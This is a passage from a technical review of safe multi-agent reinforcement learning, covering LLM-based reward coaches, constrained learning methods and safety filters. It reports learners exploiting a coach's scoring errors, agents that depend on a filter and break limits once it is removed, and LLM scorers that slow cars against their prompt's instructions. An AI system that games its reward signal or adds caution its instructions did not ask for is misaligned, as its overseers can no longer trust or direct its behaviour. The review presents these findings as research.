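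The table shows the share of 100 test drives without a collision, followed by a speed score. An average speed of 20 metres per second scores 0, and 30 scores 1. The learning cars trained for 50,000 steps. "Highway-fast" is a version of the highway that takes less computation.

| Road | No language model | Gemma3-12B drives | Gemma3-12B scores | Qwen3-14B drives | Qwen3-14B scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
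| Highway | 89% / 0.68 | 91% / 0.07 | 95% / 0.23 | 87% / 0.23 | 91% / 0.32 |
| Highway-fast | 79% / 0.64 | 94% / 0.05 | 91% / 0.22 | 72% / 0.26 | 89% / 0.26 |
| Merge | 73% / 0.74 | 75% / 0.14 | 91% / 0.39 | 31% / 0.56 | 90% / 0.30 |

Scoring improved safety on every road, most clearly on the merge, but the cars drove much more slowly. The target speed in the prompts was about 30 metres per second whenever that was safe, but with Gemma controlling the car on the highway, it averaged just under 21.

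The models were also cautious in ways that contradicted their instructions. In one case, the car was 1 second from a collision in its own lane and would have had 4 seconds in the lane to its right. The prompt recommended changing lanes in such a situation, but both models slowed down. Caution may also have looked safer in the simulator than it would be on a real road, because when the car slowed down, the traffic pulled ahead and few vehicles remained near it.

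Anvar and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the score s with the normal reward R, and the results show how noisy the experiment was. One was the average, (R + s)/2. The other subtracted 0.5 from the score before adding it to R, then rescaled the total from between −0.5 and 1.5 to between 0 and 1. The natural way to rescale it is to add 0.5 and divide by 2, which also gives (R + s)/2. The original reward, R + s, is twice that, so all three should favour the same policy. But with Qwen scoring on the highway for 50,000 steps, the success rate was 91% with the sum, 57% with the average and 80% with the rescaled version. Small differences between settings in this study are therefore weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

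The cautious driving with Gemma is a more reliable finding. Gemma provided scores for 18 combinations of road, training length and reward, and in all of them the car avoided collisions in at least 84% of drives and had a speed score below 0.5. Without a language model, the car never avoided collisions in more than 89% of drives, and its speed score was never below 0.64.

A model can also score the individual members of a team. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) presents MAPPA, in which a language model gives every action by every agent a score from 0 to 10. The agents are also language models, and they solve problems with software tools. The paper calls the scoring model a coach and reserves "judge" for a model that only rates the final result. If one agent forgets to save a file and a later agent crashes because the file is missing, the coach can check the files and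 attribute the crash to the first agent. This method assigns credit without the extra computation of replaying the episode with a different action. MAPPA is designed to improve solutions to mathematics and data problems, so it isn't evidence that a coach can prevent harm.

### Rewriting the reward during training

A language model can also write the reward function instead of scoring moves. *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to split a robot task into subtasks and write a reward for each as program code. The robots train on the first subtask, and a model that can read images examines the result. If the robots fail, the models diagnose the problem and revise the reward, up to three times, before training moves on to the next subtask.

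In one example, two robot arms had to lift a pot by 5 centimetres while keeping it level, but they didn't lift it high enough. The coach raised the reward weight on lifting from 80 to 200 and cut the weight on balance from 2 to 1, and the next attempt succeeded. Two four-legged robots also learned to take turns at a narrow gate, and the policy worked on physical robots. The aim is again coordination, but a coach that revises rewards until the task succeeds could weaken a safety term just as this one weakened the balance term.

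CRAFT changes the reward between rounds of training, but an operator might want to change it during a run, for example by telling the team to put less weight on speed and more on avoiding collisions. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, July 2026) showed that changing the reward mid-run can ruin training.

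In this system, a small language model reads an instruction and gives a weight from 0 to 5 to each of five features, such as progress towards the goal, collision avoidance and speed. The potential of a state is the weighted sum of its features, and the learners receive potential-based shaping rewards. Such shaping is guaranteed to leave the ranking of policies unchanged because the potentials cancel from one step to the next. New weights change the potentials, so the guarantee may not hold if the weights change during training.

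The replay buffer makes this worse. It stores past transitions with the reward the learner received for each at the time, and off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning train on random samples from it. Changing the weights doesn't update the saved rewards, so the learner trains on a mixture of old and new objectives.

The earlier shaping example for blue shows the effect. Its start had a potential of 2 and its waiting position 4, the discount factor was 0.9, and crossing at once was worth 7.8 against 7 for waiting. Suppose the coach now raises the potential of the waiting position to 7. Moving there should earn 0.9 × 7 − 2 = 4.3, and leaving should cost 7. If the buffer supplies both rewards from the same period, waiting is still worth 7. The other combinations give the wrong answer:

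| Reward for moving to the waiting position | Cost of leaving it | Estimated value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| old, 1.6 | old, 4 | 7 |
| new, 4.3 | new, 7 | 7 |
| old, 1.6 | new, 7 | 4.3 |
| new, 4.3 | old, 4 | 9.7 |

In the last row, waiting looks better than crossing, although the task has not changed. Q-learning can mix the rewards this way even if the weights stay fixed within each episode, because it learns the two moves from separate samples.

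Keddouri and colleagues tested this with QMIX, an off-policy team algorithm, and a buffer of 5,000 episodes. In the most extreme condition, the model set new weights before every episode. They also tried two remedies. One freezes the weights for long phases of training. The other moves each weight only a fifth of the way towards the model's latest choice:

new weight = 0.2 × model's choice + 0.8 × previous weight

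If a weight is 1 and the model asks for 5, the weight becomes 1.8 after one episode and 2.44 after two. The table gives success rates after 100,000 training episodes, averaged over five runs:

| Shaping | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging | SMAC 3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Frozen in phases | 84.1% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
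| Smoothed | 86.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

In Simple Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. The agents could already do this fairly well, but the changing weights destroyed most of that ability. In Level-Based Foraging, agents have to pick up food together and almost never discover this by themselves, so even unstable hints helped. SMAC 3m is a battle between two teams of three that the agents nearly always won anyway. Keddouri and colleagues hypothesize that the danger depends on how competent the team is without shaping, but they have only one task for each level of competence.

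The collapse in Simple Spread happened in all five runs, but its cause is less certain. After a change of instruction, smoothing brings a weight from 1 to 4.95 within 20 episodes, while the buffer still holds thousands of episodes with the old rewards, so smoothing can't have solved the problem of old rewards. It does reduce random variation in the model's answers between episodes, and that variation may have contributed more to the collapse. With VDN, a simpler algorithm, setting new weights every episode reduced success only from 80.0% to 75.2%. Testing different buffer sizes would help separate the explanations, but Keddouri and colleagues leave this to future work.

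An alternative would be to store the features in the buffer and recalculate each reward with the current weights. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August 2026, found no controlled study comparing such storage choices. It also notes that on-policy algorithms avoid the outdated rewards but must still learn from a reward that keeps changing.

Keddouri and colleagues ran two further tests relevant to the claim that operators can update a rule by editing a sentence. First, they gave ten different instructions to a team that had finished training. The team behaved identically each time, with a success rate of 85% and a collision rate of 22%, because the agents' policies didn't take the instruction as an input. (SMALL does give its learners the rule's embedding.) In the second test, the researchers trained a finished team for another 5,000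 episodes with weights for "avoid collisions". Its success rate fell from 80.0% to 0.5%, even though the weights stayed fixed during the extra training.

The instruction "avoid collisions" acts only through potential-based shaping, which doesn't change how policies rank on task reward. Even if training were perfectly stable, the instruction couldn't make a safe policy outrank a riskier one that earns more task reward.

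### Mistakes, delay and expense

When a coach misses some violations, the average penalty per violation falls. In the crossing example, blue's break-even penalty was 5. If the coach subtracts 6 but notices only 80% of collisions, the average penalty per collision is 4.8, and a perfectly trained blue takes the risk.

False alarms have the opposite effect. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 steps contain a violation, and a model catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the safe steps. About 50 of its roughly 59 penalties are then for safe behaviour. Random errors of this kind mainly make the learners' signal noisier, but if the model keeps flagging the same harmless move, the learners will learn to avoid it. This could produce the kind of excessive caution seen in the driving study.

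Learners can also exploit the coach's systematic errors. In MAPPA, the coach happened to give higher scores for regression problems, which ask for a number, than for classification problems, which ask for a category, so the agents began to favour regression. In a safety setting, the same process would steer learners towards whatever harm the coach overlooks. Anvar and colleagues' scoring prompt, for instance, included the time to collision only for the car's current lane, so a risky swerve into a narrow gap would affect the score only once the car was already in the new lane.

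WaltzRL's feedback agent trained alongside its partner and could adjust to the partner's behaviour. The scoring models in MAPPA and the driving study stay fixed, and MAPPA's coach can't see its past scores, so it can't detect patterns in the bad behaviour it fails to penalise. A more capable model would probably make fewer mistakes. The models that judged, scored or steered in SMALL, the firefighting experiments and the driving study had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

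Delay matters most when the model controls actions directly. Keddouri and colleagues' model took about 200 milliseconds to answer, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres. A coach that only shapes rewards can respond more slowly, but each query adds to the training time. At 200 milliseconds each, one query per episode adds about 5.6 hours to a run of 100,000 episodes. One query per step in Simple Spread, which has 25 steps per episode, would add nearly six days unless the system handled many queries at once. In the firefighting experiments, the free-text controller with Llama more than doubled the training time.

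Wang and colleagues suggest combining language-based costs with a shield or a barrier function. The language model would interpret the rule, and the shield or barrier function would block actions that break it. This could prevent the violations that remain under SMALL. However, the shield would still need a model of the environment, and it would enforce a misinterpreted rule as strictly as a correct one. Someone would have to check the interpretation before training, which is easier for one fixed rule than for millions of separate scores.

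## Putting the constraint in the learners instead of using a coach

A coach is an extra component that someone has to build, check, and then maintain or remove after training. Constrained learning avoids this by training the learners to keep the safety cost within a budget. If training succeeds, the finished policies are safe without a coach, and each agent can act on its own observations.

This approach also requires less from the designer, who doesn't need to model the environment or guess how many points to deduct for a collision. The designer decides how much harm to tolerate, such as one collision in ten crossings, and the algorithm calculates the penalty.

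### How the multiplier sets the penalty

Let J_r be the expected task return, J_c the expected total safety cost and d the budget. The learners have to maximise J_r while keeping J_c ≤ d. Most algorithms combine the two into one objective, called the Lagrangian:

J_r − λ(J_c − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of each unit of safety cost. The learners change their policies to increase the objective, and the algorithm regularly updates the multiplier:

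λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

η is the step size. The multiplier rises when the cost is over budget and falls when it is under, but never below zero.

Take blue's crossing again. Crossing at once earns 10 with a 0.2 chance of a collision, and waiting earns 9 with no risk. Suppose the budget is 0.1 collisions per crossing, η is 12 and λ starts at zero. In each round, blue makes 100 crossings using the better option for the current λ. In the first round it crosses at once and collides about 20 times, so J_c is 0.2 and λ becomes 0 + 12 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 1.2. The next rounds go like this:

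| Round | λ | Objective if blue crosses at once | Objective if blue waits | Expected collisions | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 20 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 9.88 | 9.12 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 9.76 | 9.24 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 9.64 | 9.36 | 20 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 9.52 | 9.48 | 20 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 0 | 4.8 |

The algorithm found a penalty above the break-even value of 5 without being given the probability of a collision. But this took about 100 collisions, because λ grows only after the algorithm observes costs above the budget. Starting λ at 6 would have prevented those collisions, but that means choosing the penalty by hand.

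After round 6, λ is back at 4.8 and blue again crosses at once. Blue keeps alternating, and its long-run average is one collision in ten crossings, exactly what the budget allows. A policy that crossed at once half the time would have the same average, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under a constraint may have to choose at random.

The multiplier can also adjust when a teammate's behaviour changes, which a fixed penalty can't. Once a more careful orange has cut the risk to 0.1, the break-even penalty rises to 10, and λ would climb past 10 if the budget were 0.05. Under the original budget of 0.1, crossing immediately would now be acceptable, so λ would not rise.

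A budget on the average doesn't limit how bad a single episode can be. Over 100 episodes, ten collisions in one episode give the same average as one collision in each of ten episodes. Kushwaha and colleagues describe stricter alternatives, such as limiting the average over the worst few per cent of episodes, but most algorithms use the plain average.

### What MACPO guarantees

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba et al., 2021) introduced two algorithms that later work still uses as baselines. The first, MACPO, addresses a problem with simultaneous updates, which is that each agent's update is based on teammates' policies that are about to change. MACPO instead updates agents one at a time, in a new random order each round. Each agent accounts for the policies its teammates have just adopted when it estimates the team's reward. Each update may change the agent's policy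 only slightly and must keep its predicted cost within its budget.

The prediction includes a margin for error:

new cost ≤ old cost + predicted change + ν × total change in all the agents' policies

The total adds up each agent's largest change in any state, measured by KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The factor ν is 4γA/(1 − γ)², where A is the most that any single action can raise or lower the expected cost. With γ = 0.9 and A = 1, ν is 360. If the team is 0.1 under budget and the predicted change in cost is zero, the total can be at most about 0.00028. A single agent would use all of that by going from choosing "right" 50% of the time to choosing it 51.2% of the time.

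Gu and colleagues prove that, with steps this small, the team's reward never falls and its policies satisfy every constraint after every update. The theorem also covers the policies the team starts with, so the team has to be safe before it has learned anything. Their algorithm still allows an unsafe start, and the experiments used one.

The practical version of MACPO weakens the guarantee further. It can't check how much a policy changes in every state of a large environment, so it averages the change over sampled states. It also replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations. An update can therefore exceed the cost budget, in which case a recovery step reduces the cost without regard to reward.

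The second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses multipliers instead of solving a constrained problem at each update. It is simpler and takes less computation, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it doesn't guarantee hard constraints.

Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots in which different agents controlled different body parts, with a cost for entering unsafe areas. Both algorithms quickly learned to satisfy the constraints, while three ordinary team algorithms violated them heavily. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, but neither earned more than HAPPO, one of the unsafe algorithms, on any task. Since the agents usually shared one body, these results are weak evidence about separate robots that must avoid each other.

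MAPPO-Lagrangian may be sensitive to the starting value of λ, although the *Review* also credits it with avoiding this problem because the multiplier adapts. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that the official code updates λ with a step size of 10⁻⁷. At that rate, a team that was 100 over budget at each of 10,000 updates would raise λ by only 0.1, so the starting value is in effect a fixed penalty. In their tests, a starting value of 1 led to frequent violations, while 5 made the agents safe but poor at the task. Raising the step size to 0.003 made training unstable.

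### Aiming for no violations

For robots, the natural collision budget d is zero. J_c − d can then never be negative, so λ can rise but never fall. A neural network will probably keep making occasional mistakes, and each one raises λ. Eventually λ can become so large that a single violation causes an update big enough to ruin a good policy.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Def-MARL, removes the multiplier. It measures the task by a cost J, such as distance from the goal, and adds a limit z on that cost. Let h be the worst violation at any point in the episode, positive if the agents ever break the safety rule. The agents then minimise:

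max(h, J − z)

If the result is zero or less, the policy is safe and meets the limit. This way of writing the problem is called the epigraph form. Suppose a fast route has a task cost of 5 and a violation of 0.2, and a slow route has a task cost of 8 and an h of −0.1:

| Limit z | Fast route | Slow route | Better route | Zero or less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 2 | fast | no |
| 7.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | slow | no |
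| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | slow | yes |

The smallest limit that works is 8, which selects the slow, safe route. A large z doesn't produce large updates because z is subtracted rather than multiplied.

During training, the agents practise with many values of z. Afterwards, each agent uses a learned network to predict its own worst future violation, and searches for the smallest z at which the network predicts it will stay safe. In theory, connected agents should then all use the largest z that any of them found, but skipping this step made little difference in the tests.

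That network somewhat weakens the claim that constrained learning needs no second component. The network is part of each agent and doesn't block actions, but it keeps running after training and sets how cautious the agent is. The designer also chooses a safety margin for its predictions. On one task with three agents, raising the margin from zero to its maximum increased the share of agents that stayed safe from 93.4% to 100%, but also increased the average task cost from 0.102 to 0.127.

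The simulations covered eight tasks, six in a simple particle world and two with a running robot. No other method did as well on both safety and task cost across all eight. With three agents in the particle world, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe for the whole episode, depending on the task. That is close to the goal of zero violations, but the rate is per agent, so at 98%, up to 6% of episodes could include an unsafe agent. A policy trained with eight agents and tested with 512 kept 99.5% of them safe, which leaves two or three unsafe agents in an average episode.

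Zhang and colleagues then flew the policies on Crazyflie drones, which are small quadcopters. Three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals, and they did so safely from all 16 starting positions. A central planner with a model of the drones' dynamics succeeded from none of them, or from 87.5% when it was also given each drone's goal. Seven drones also succeeded in all nine of their runs. These results are good, but the samples are small. A system that failed one run in ten would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding 16 times in a row.

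All these results are for trained policies. Def-MARL's safety guarantee assumes training has produced the optimal policy and accurate predictions, so it doesn't apply while the agents are still learning.

### Exploring within a budget

A constraint can also make a team too cautious. If its first attempts to cooperate end in collisions, λ rises, and the agents may learn to stand still before they find out how much reward cooperation brings. Aydeniz and colleagues saw this with constrained MAPPO in games where agents had to reach a landmark or catch an opponent.

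The common remedy is a bonus for varied actions, but this makes agents behave more randomly even when they are close together. Aydeniz and colleagues' method, E2C, rewards varied observations instead. In the simplest version, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has made that observation in the episode, so the fourth time earns 0.25. For more complex observations, the bonus depends on how much the new one differs from similar earlier ones.

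E2C can also give the whole team one budget and one multiplier, instead of a separate pair for each agent. This suits collisions, which depend on the joint action. In a task where several rovers had to observe the same point together, the team budget worked better as the number of rovers grew. In two games against a learning opponent, the team budget made little difference. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) reports that both versions beat constrained MAPPO on two tasks, but the team version was the best on only one.

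The mathematical case for the team budget has a gap. The 2024 paper extends MACPO's cost bound to team costs but still bases its prediction on one agent's change. Suppose blue and orange are on either side of an empty cell and each steps into it half the time, so they collide with probability 0.25. If both raise their rate to 0.6, the probability rises by 0.11 to 0.36. Blue's change alone would raise it by 0.05. When the discount factor is zero, the bound has no margin for error, so it allows an increase of only 0.05 and is false as stated. E2C trains with a multiplier, so its experimental results don't depend on this bound.

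The paper reports that E2C reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 50% compared with MAPPO trained without any constraint. In one rover test, constrained MAPPO had a slightly lower safety cost than E2C but did much worse at the task, so E2C's main advantage there was task performance. The safety budgets were also generous. In rover tests where agents incurred a cost for each collision and episodes lasted at most 80 steps, team limits ranged from 20 to 75, so a team could satisfy its constraint and still collide many times.

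### Predicting hazards and warning teammates

A multiplier responds to violations after they happen. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) adds a hazard predictor to each agent so that it can respond earlier. The agent uses its own observation to estimate the probability that it will incur a safety cost within the next eight steps. If the estimate is above a threshold, it posts a message on a shared board with a summary of its state, its intentions, whether it will give way and its estimate of the danger. Each agent can read up to three messages before it acts. The threshold adjusts so that agents post about 5% of the time.

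Patel and Truong compared the methods on four tasks in which simulated robots had to move quickly without incurring too much safety cost. The budget was 25 per episode. "Best return within budget" is the highest return at any checkpoint whose average cost met the budget, averaged over the four tasks. The last two columns give the range across the tasks:

| Method | Best return within budget | Final cost | Highest cost at any checkpoint | Test episodes over budget |
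|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 1.54 | 3–4 | 0% |
| MACPO | 738 | 6.94 | 0–27 | 0–1% |
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 12.30 | 126–154 | 29–45% |

Co2PO earned about 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but its costs peaked at five to six times the budget. (Another table in the paper gives an average peak of 231, which is higher than any of the individual peaks.) Patel and Truong acknowledge the violations and say the method aims for a safe final policy, not safe training. They describe the violations as confined to early training, but by their own figures Co2PO took 1.6 to 2.8 million steps to meet the budget, in runs of 3 million.

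The comparison also depends on the initial value of λ, which was 0.78 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 0.1 for Co2PO. The MAPPO-Lagrangian team therefore started with nearly eight times the penalty, which may explain part of the difference in early violations and perhaps some of the difference in reward.

On two harder navigation tasks, every method exceeded the budget in every test episode. Co2PO beat MAPPO-Lagrangian on an easier version, but all the methods had zero safety cost there, so the result isn't evidence of better safety.

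The researchers tested Co2PO with parts removed. Without the shared board, two of the robots earned less reward but stayed within budget. When the researchers stopped training the predictor to recognise hazards, one robot's best return within budget fell from 1,468 to 566, and its final cost rose from 11.3 to 28.2.

### Where constraints and coaches overlap

The multiplier acts much like a coach that adjusts rewards. For a fixed λ, maximising the Lagrangian is the same as maximising the task reward minus λ for each unit of safety cost, because the term λd doesn't depend on the policy. The algorithm that updates λ monitors the team and adjusts the reward it learns from, and is no longer used after training. One could reasonably call it a very simple automatic coach that sets penalties using one number for each constraint.

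Putting the constraint in the learners also doesn't settle which agent is responsible for the cost. Zheng and colleagues set a single multiplier from the whole team's cost, then divide the penalty among the agents according to their influence to determine which ones should change.

Co2PO's predictor comes closer to being a coach, since it forecasts danger and prompts agents to warn each other. But an agent can ignore the warning, and the predictor, like the learned coaches, needs examples of harm before it can forecast danger.

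The practical difference is whether a method can prevent harm while the agents are still learning:

| Method | Harm during training | Harm by the finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO in theory | within budget after every update, if the team starts safe | within budget on average |
| MACPO in practice | usually limited, but updates can break the budget | usually within budget, though not on harder tasks |
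| MAPPO-Lagrangian | depends heavily on the starting multiplier | often within budget, though not on harder tasks |
| Def-MARL | no guarantee | few violations in simulation and none in the drone tests |
| E2C | λ responds after costs exceed the budget | lower costs, within budgets that can allow many collisions |
| Co2PO | large violations for much of training | within budget on average on the four speed tasks |

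The low costs for MAPPO-Lagrangian in Patel and Truong's tests may understate the harm during training. Patel and Truong measured costs at checkpoints where agents made no random moves, but exploration between checkpoints could have caused more violations.

This may not matter for a team that trains in a simulator, and constrained learning can avoid the work of building a shield. Kushwaha and colleagues note that researchers often use shields or other external filters where even one collision is too many. A team could combine these with a constraint.

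## Whether agents trained under a coach stay safe without it

A shield can protect a team of agents during training but may not be available afterwards. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, give the example of motion-capture equipment, which can prevent collisions in a laboratory but not outside it. Researchers disagree about how safe the agents' own policies will be without the shield.

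Supporters of coaching argue that learners protected by a coach can focus their exploration on the task. Dawood and colleagues' coached robots, for example, learned to hold their formation in about a quarter as many episodes as uncoached robots.

Critics argue that agents don't learn to avoid mistakes whose consequences they never experience. Blocking actions can also keep agents from discovering good joint behaviour, much as safety budgets led some teams of agents in Aydeniz and colleagues' work to stand still.

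### When relying on the coach pays

If a coach replaces unsafe proposals without penalizing the learner, training doesn't discourage those proposals and sometimes even rewards them. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot loses 0.1 points for each step it takes to reach a loading bay. Driving carefully takes 14 steps, so the robot loses 1.4 points. Driving at full speed takes 10 steps and loses only 1 point, but this works only because the coach brakes for the last four steps. Training therefore teaches the robot to drive at full speed, and without the coach it hits the wall.

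A penalty p for each intervention can correct this. The fast approach then loses 1 + 4p in reward, so careful driving is better when p is above 0.1.

The same penalty can make the robot too cautious, because a coach often intervenes when harm is only possible. Suppose a busy doorway triggers three interventions however well the robot drives, while a detour adds five steps. With a penalty of p per intervention, the doorway reduces the robot's reward by 3p and the detour reduces it by 0.5, so the robot avoids the doorway once p is above about 0.17. Only a penalty between 0.1 and 0.17 stops the robot from relying on the brakes without also making it avoid the doorway.

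### Switching off a filter after training

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether agents trained with a safety filter, such as a shield, depend on it to stay safe in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. "Run time assurance" is the engineering term for such a filter. They trained 880 agents, each learning alone, so the study provides no evidence about teams.

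Two of the five training configurations had no filter, and one of these penalised violations. Of the three with a filter, one had no penalty, one penalised each intervention, and one recorded the filter's action in the training data as if the agent had chosen it.

The filters also differed. A switching filter hands control to a backup controller at the last moment, while a correcting filter makes the smallest change that satisfies a barrier condition. Each had an explicit version, which uses a safe region that engineers define in advance, and an implicit version, which simulates the backup controller, as *MAMPS* does.

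In the main task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to dock with it. The speed limit is about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres and falls as the two get closer. The table shows results for agents trained with PPO on the two-dimensional version of the task. Each row averages ten agents, each tested 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

| Filter | Penalty for interventions | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Interventions per episode, filter on | Violations per episode, filter off |
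|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | no | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Explicit switching | yes | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Implicit switching | no | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| Implicit switching | yes | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| Explicit correcting | no | 96% | 23% | 288 | 127 |
| Explicit correcting | yes | 93% | 80% | 199 | 153 |
| Implicit correcting | no | 96% | 19% | 290 | 115 |
| Implicit correcting | yes | 95% | 77% | 205 | 156 |

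Without a penalty during training, three of the four filters produced agents that usually failed to dock once the filter was removed. Agents trained with the fourth, the explicit switching filter, docked almost as often without it, but they still depended on it for safety and broke the safety limits about 155 times in episodes that lasted about 230 steps when it was removed.

The unpenalised agents seem to have relied on the filter to stop them. With the implicit switching filter on, their episodes lasted 483 steps on average, including 137 interventions. Agents that had trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations took 709 steps and triggered the same filter less than once per episode.

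In this version of the task, agents trained with the intervention penalty learned to stay within the limits on their own under only one of the four filters, which may be because the penalty was small. Each intervention deducted 0.001 points, while docking earned 1 point and speeding lost at least 0.1 points per step. An agent with 108 interventions lost only about 0.11 points for them. Agents trained without the penalty scored −22.5 with the explicit switching filter on, which is far too low for 242 deductions of 0.001 to explain, so this filter probably let agents exceed the speed limit before it intervened. If so, the agents trained with both this filter and the penalty were also learning from the larger deduction for speeding. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

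The penalty worked better in three dimensions. Penalised agents trained with any of three filters docked in about 90% of tests without the filter, with 1 to 6 violations per episode. Those trained with the implicit correcting filter never learned the task.

PPO, an on-policy algorithm, did worst when the filter's action was recorded as the agent's own. On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum for 200 steps, PPO agents trained this way succeeded with the filter on but lasted only 65 steps on average without it. The other agents trained with a filter balanced the pendulum just as well without it, so agents don't always come to depend on the filter.

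Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training without a filter and penalising violations worked best, and that a filter with a penalty is the best choice where training has to be safe. The unfiltered agents had only about one violation per episode in the final tests. Their docking rate ranged from 68% to 93% across four groups trained in the same configuration, so modest differences in the table's docking rates may be noise. The ranking is based on the finished policy, so it doesn't count the violations that the unfiltered agents committed while learning.

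### Changing the kind of rescue

Turchetta and colleagues propose changing the type of protection as the student improves. They compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with an adult ready to catch the child, and later with only elbow and knee guards. In their method, an automatic instructor moves the student to a safe state whenever it enters a dangerous one. The student has to learn a policy that needs few rescues.

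This requirement also limits how often episodes can end in harm after the instructor leaves. Until the first rescue, an episode goes the same way with or without the instructor. An episode without the instructor can therefore end in harm only if the instructor would have had to rescue the student or would have failed to save it. If a student needs 3 rescues per 100 episodes and the instructor misses 1 accident per 100, at most 4% of episodes can end in harm without the instructor.

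The first experiment shows why a single kind of rescue may not be enough. A student must cross a grid of lakes, and its moves go astray 20% of the time. A soft rescue moves it back one step. Soft rescues let the student explore and find the goal, but its progress then stalls because it can recover from mistakes that would be fatal in the real environment. A hard rescue sends it back to the start, which is closer to a real failure, but students that only had hard rescues didn't explore enough to reach the goal. The best curriculum began with soft rescues, then switched to hard ones.

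The instructor learns when to switch between kinds of rescue by training a series of students, 30 in the lake experiment. It moves a student to the next kind once the student earns enough reward and needs few enough rescues.

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, with a narrow and a wide version of the safe funnel above the landing pad. The narrow one makes it easier to find the pad but hides much of the environment. The table shows averages for ten students per row, all tested without the instructor:

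| Training | Successful landings | Failures in testing | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructor | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |
| Narrow funnel only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Narrow, then wide | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |

Students trained under fixed protection were much less safe on their own than students that had crashed more than a thousand times in training. Changing the funnel during training removed most of this difference and kept training failures very low. The same curriculum also worked for students with noisy sensors, which failed 10.5% of their tests, compared with 11.8% for similar students trained without an instructor. Reusing a curriculum matters because the instructor needs to train earlier students before it has a good one. None of these students trained alongside other students.

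### Fading the coach out

The coach can also step back gradually. In *An Advisor-Based Architecture for a Sample-Efficient Training of Autonomous Navigation Agents*, Wijesinghe, Tissera and colleagues (2023) trained a single agent to drive a robot to a goal without hitting obstacles. The advisor combined a standard goal-reaching method with a simple obstacle-avoidance rule. In simulated and physical experiments, limited help from the advisor in collecting data made training more effective, but constant help lowered the agent's performance.

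Under the schedule, the robot takes the advisor's proposed action if the learner's value estimate for it is higher than for the learner's own. Otherwise, the robot follows the advisor with a probability that starts high and falls during training. After a set episode, the robot ignores the advisor. This fixed cutoff guarantees that the learner gets practice on its own, but it doesn't depend on whether the learner is ready.

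*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) instead ties the coach's withdrawal to the student's recent behaviour. The student is a single car learning to change lanes on a simulated motorway. The coach is a policy from a simpler driving task, and it doesn't have to be especially good at the new one.

The safety cost depends on how close the car is to other vehicles. A gap of at least 1.2 seconds costs nothing, and smaller gaps cost more. At 20 metres per second, for example, the safe gap is 24 metres, and a gap of 18 metres costs 0.25. If the cost goes above a threshold τ, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. After each round of training, the threshold changes:

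new τ = τ + κ(target intervention rate − recent intervention rate)

τ stays between zero and a set maximum. The step size κ is 0.5, and a target rate of 5% worked best. If τ is 0.20 and the teacher has recently driven 3% of the time, τ rises to 0.21, so the student can get slightly closer to other cars before the teacher steps in. If the teacher has driven 25% of the time, τ falls to 0.10.

A weakness of this rule is that a higher threshold reduces interventions even if the student drives no better, and the lower intervention rate then raises the threshold again. The teacher could therefore stop intervening partly because the threshold had risen. Checking the safety cost directly would show whether this was happening.

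The teacher also influences what the student learns from each action. Huang and colleagues add β log π_T to the reward, where π_T is the probability that the teacher would choose that action and β is the multiplier on the safety constraint. When β is 0.5, the student loses about 0.05 points for an action the teacher would choose 90% of the time, but 1.15 for one it would choose 10% of the time. β falls as the student gets safer. At 0.1, the losses are only 0.01 and 0.23, so the student is freer to act differently from its teacher.

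Finally, the method gives less weight to the teacher's examples when the student is less likely than the teacher to choose the same action. The weight is the student's probability of choosing the action divided by the teacher's, within set limits. If the teacher chose an action with probability 0.8 and the student would have chosen it with probability 0.2, the weight is 0.25. This makes updates more stable, but the student can learn little from actions it would rarely choose, including some it needs. The similar correction for a shield's replacement actions has the same drawback.

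The results in medium traffic were:

| Driver | Safety cost | Episodes with a crash | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 1.96 | 75% | 20.26 |
| Teacher | 0.25 | 1% | 18.82 |
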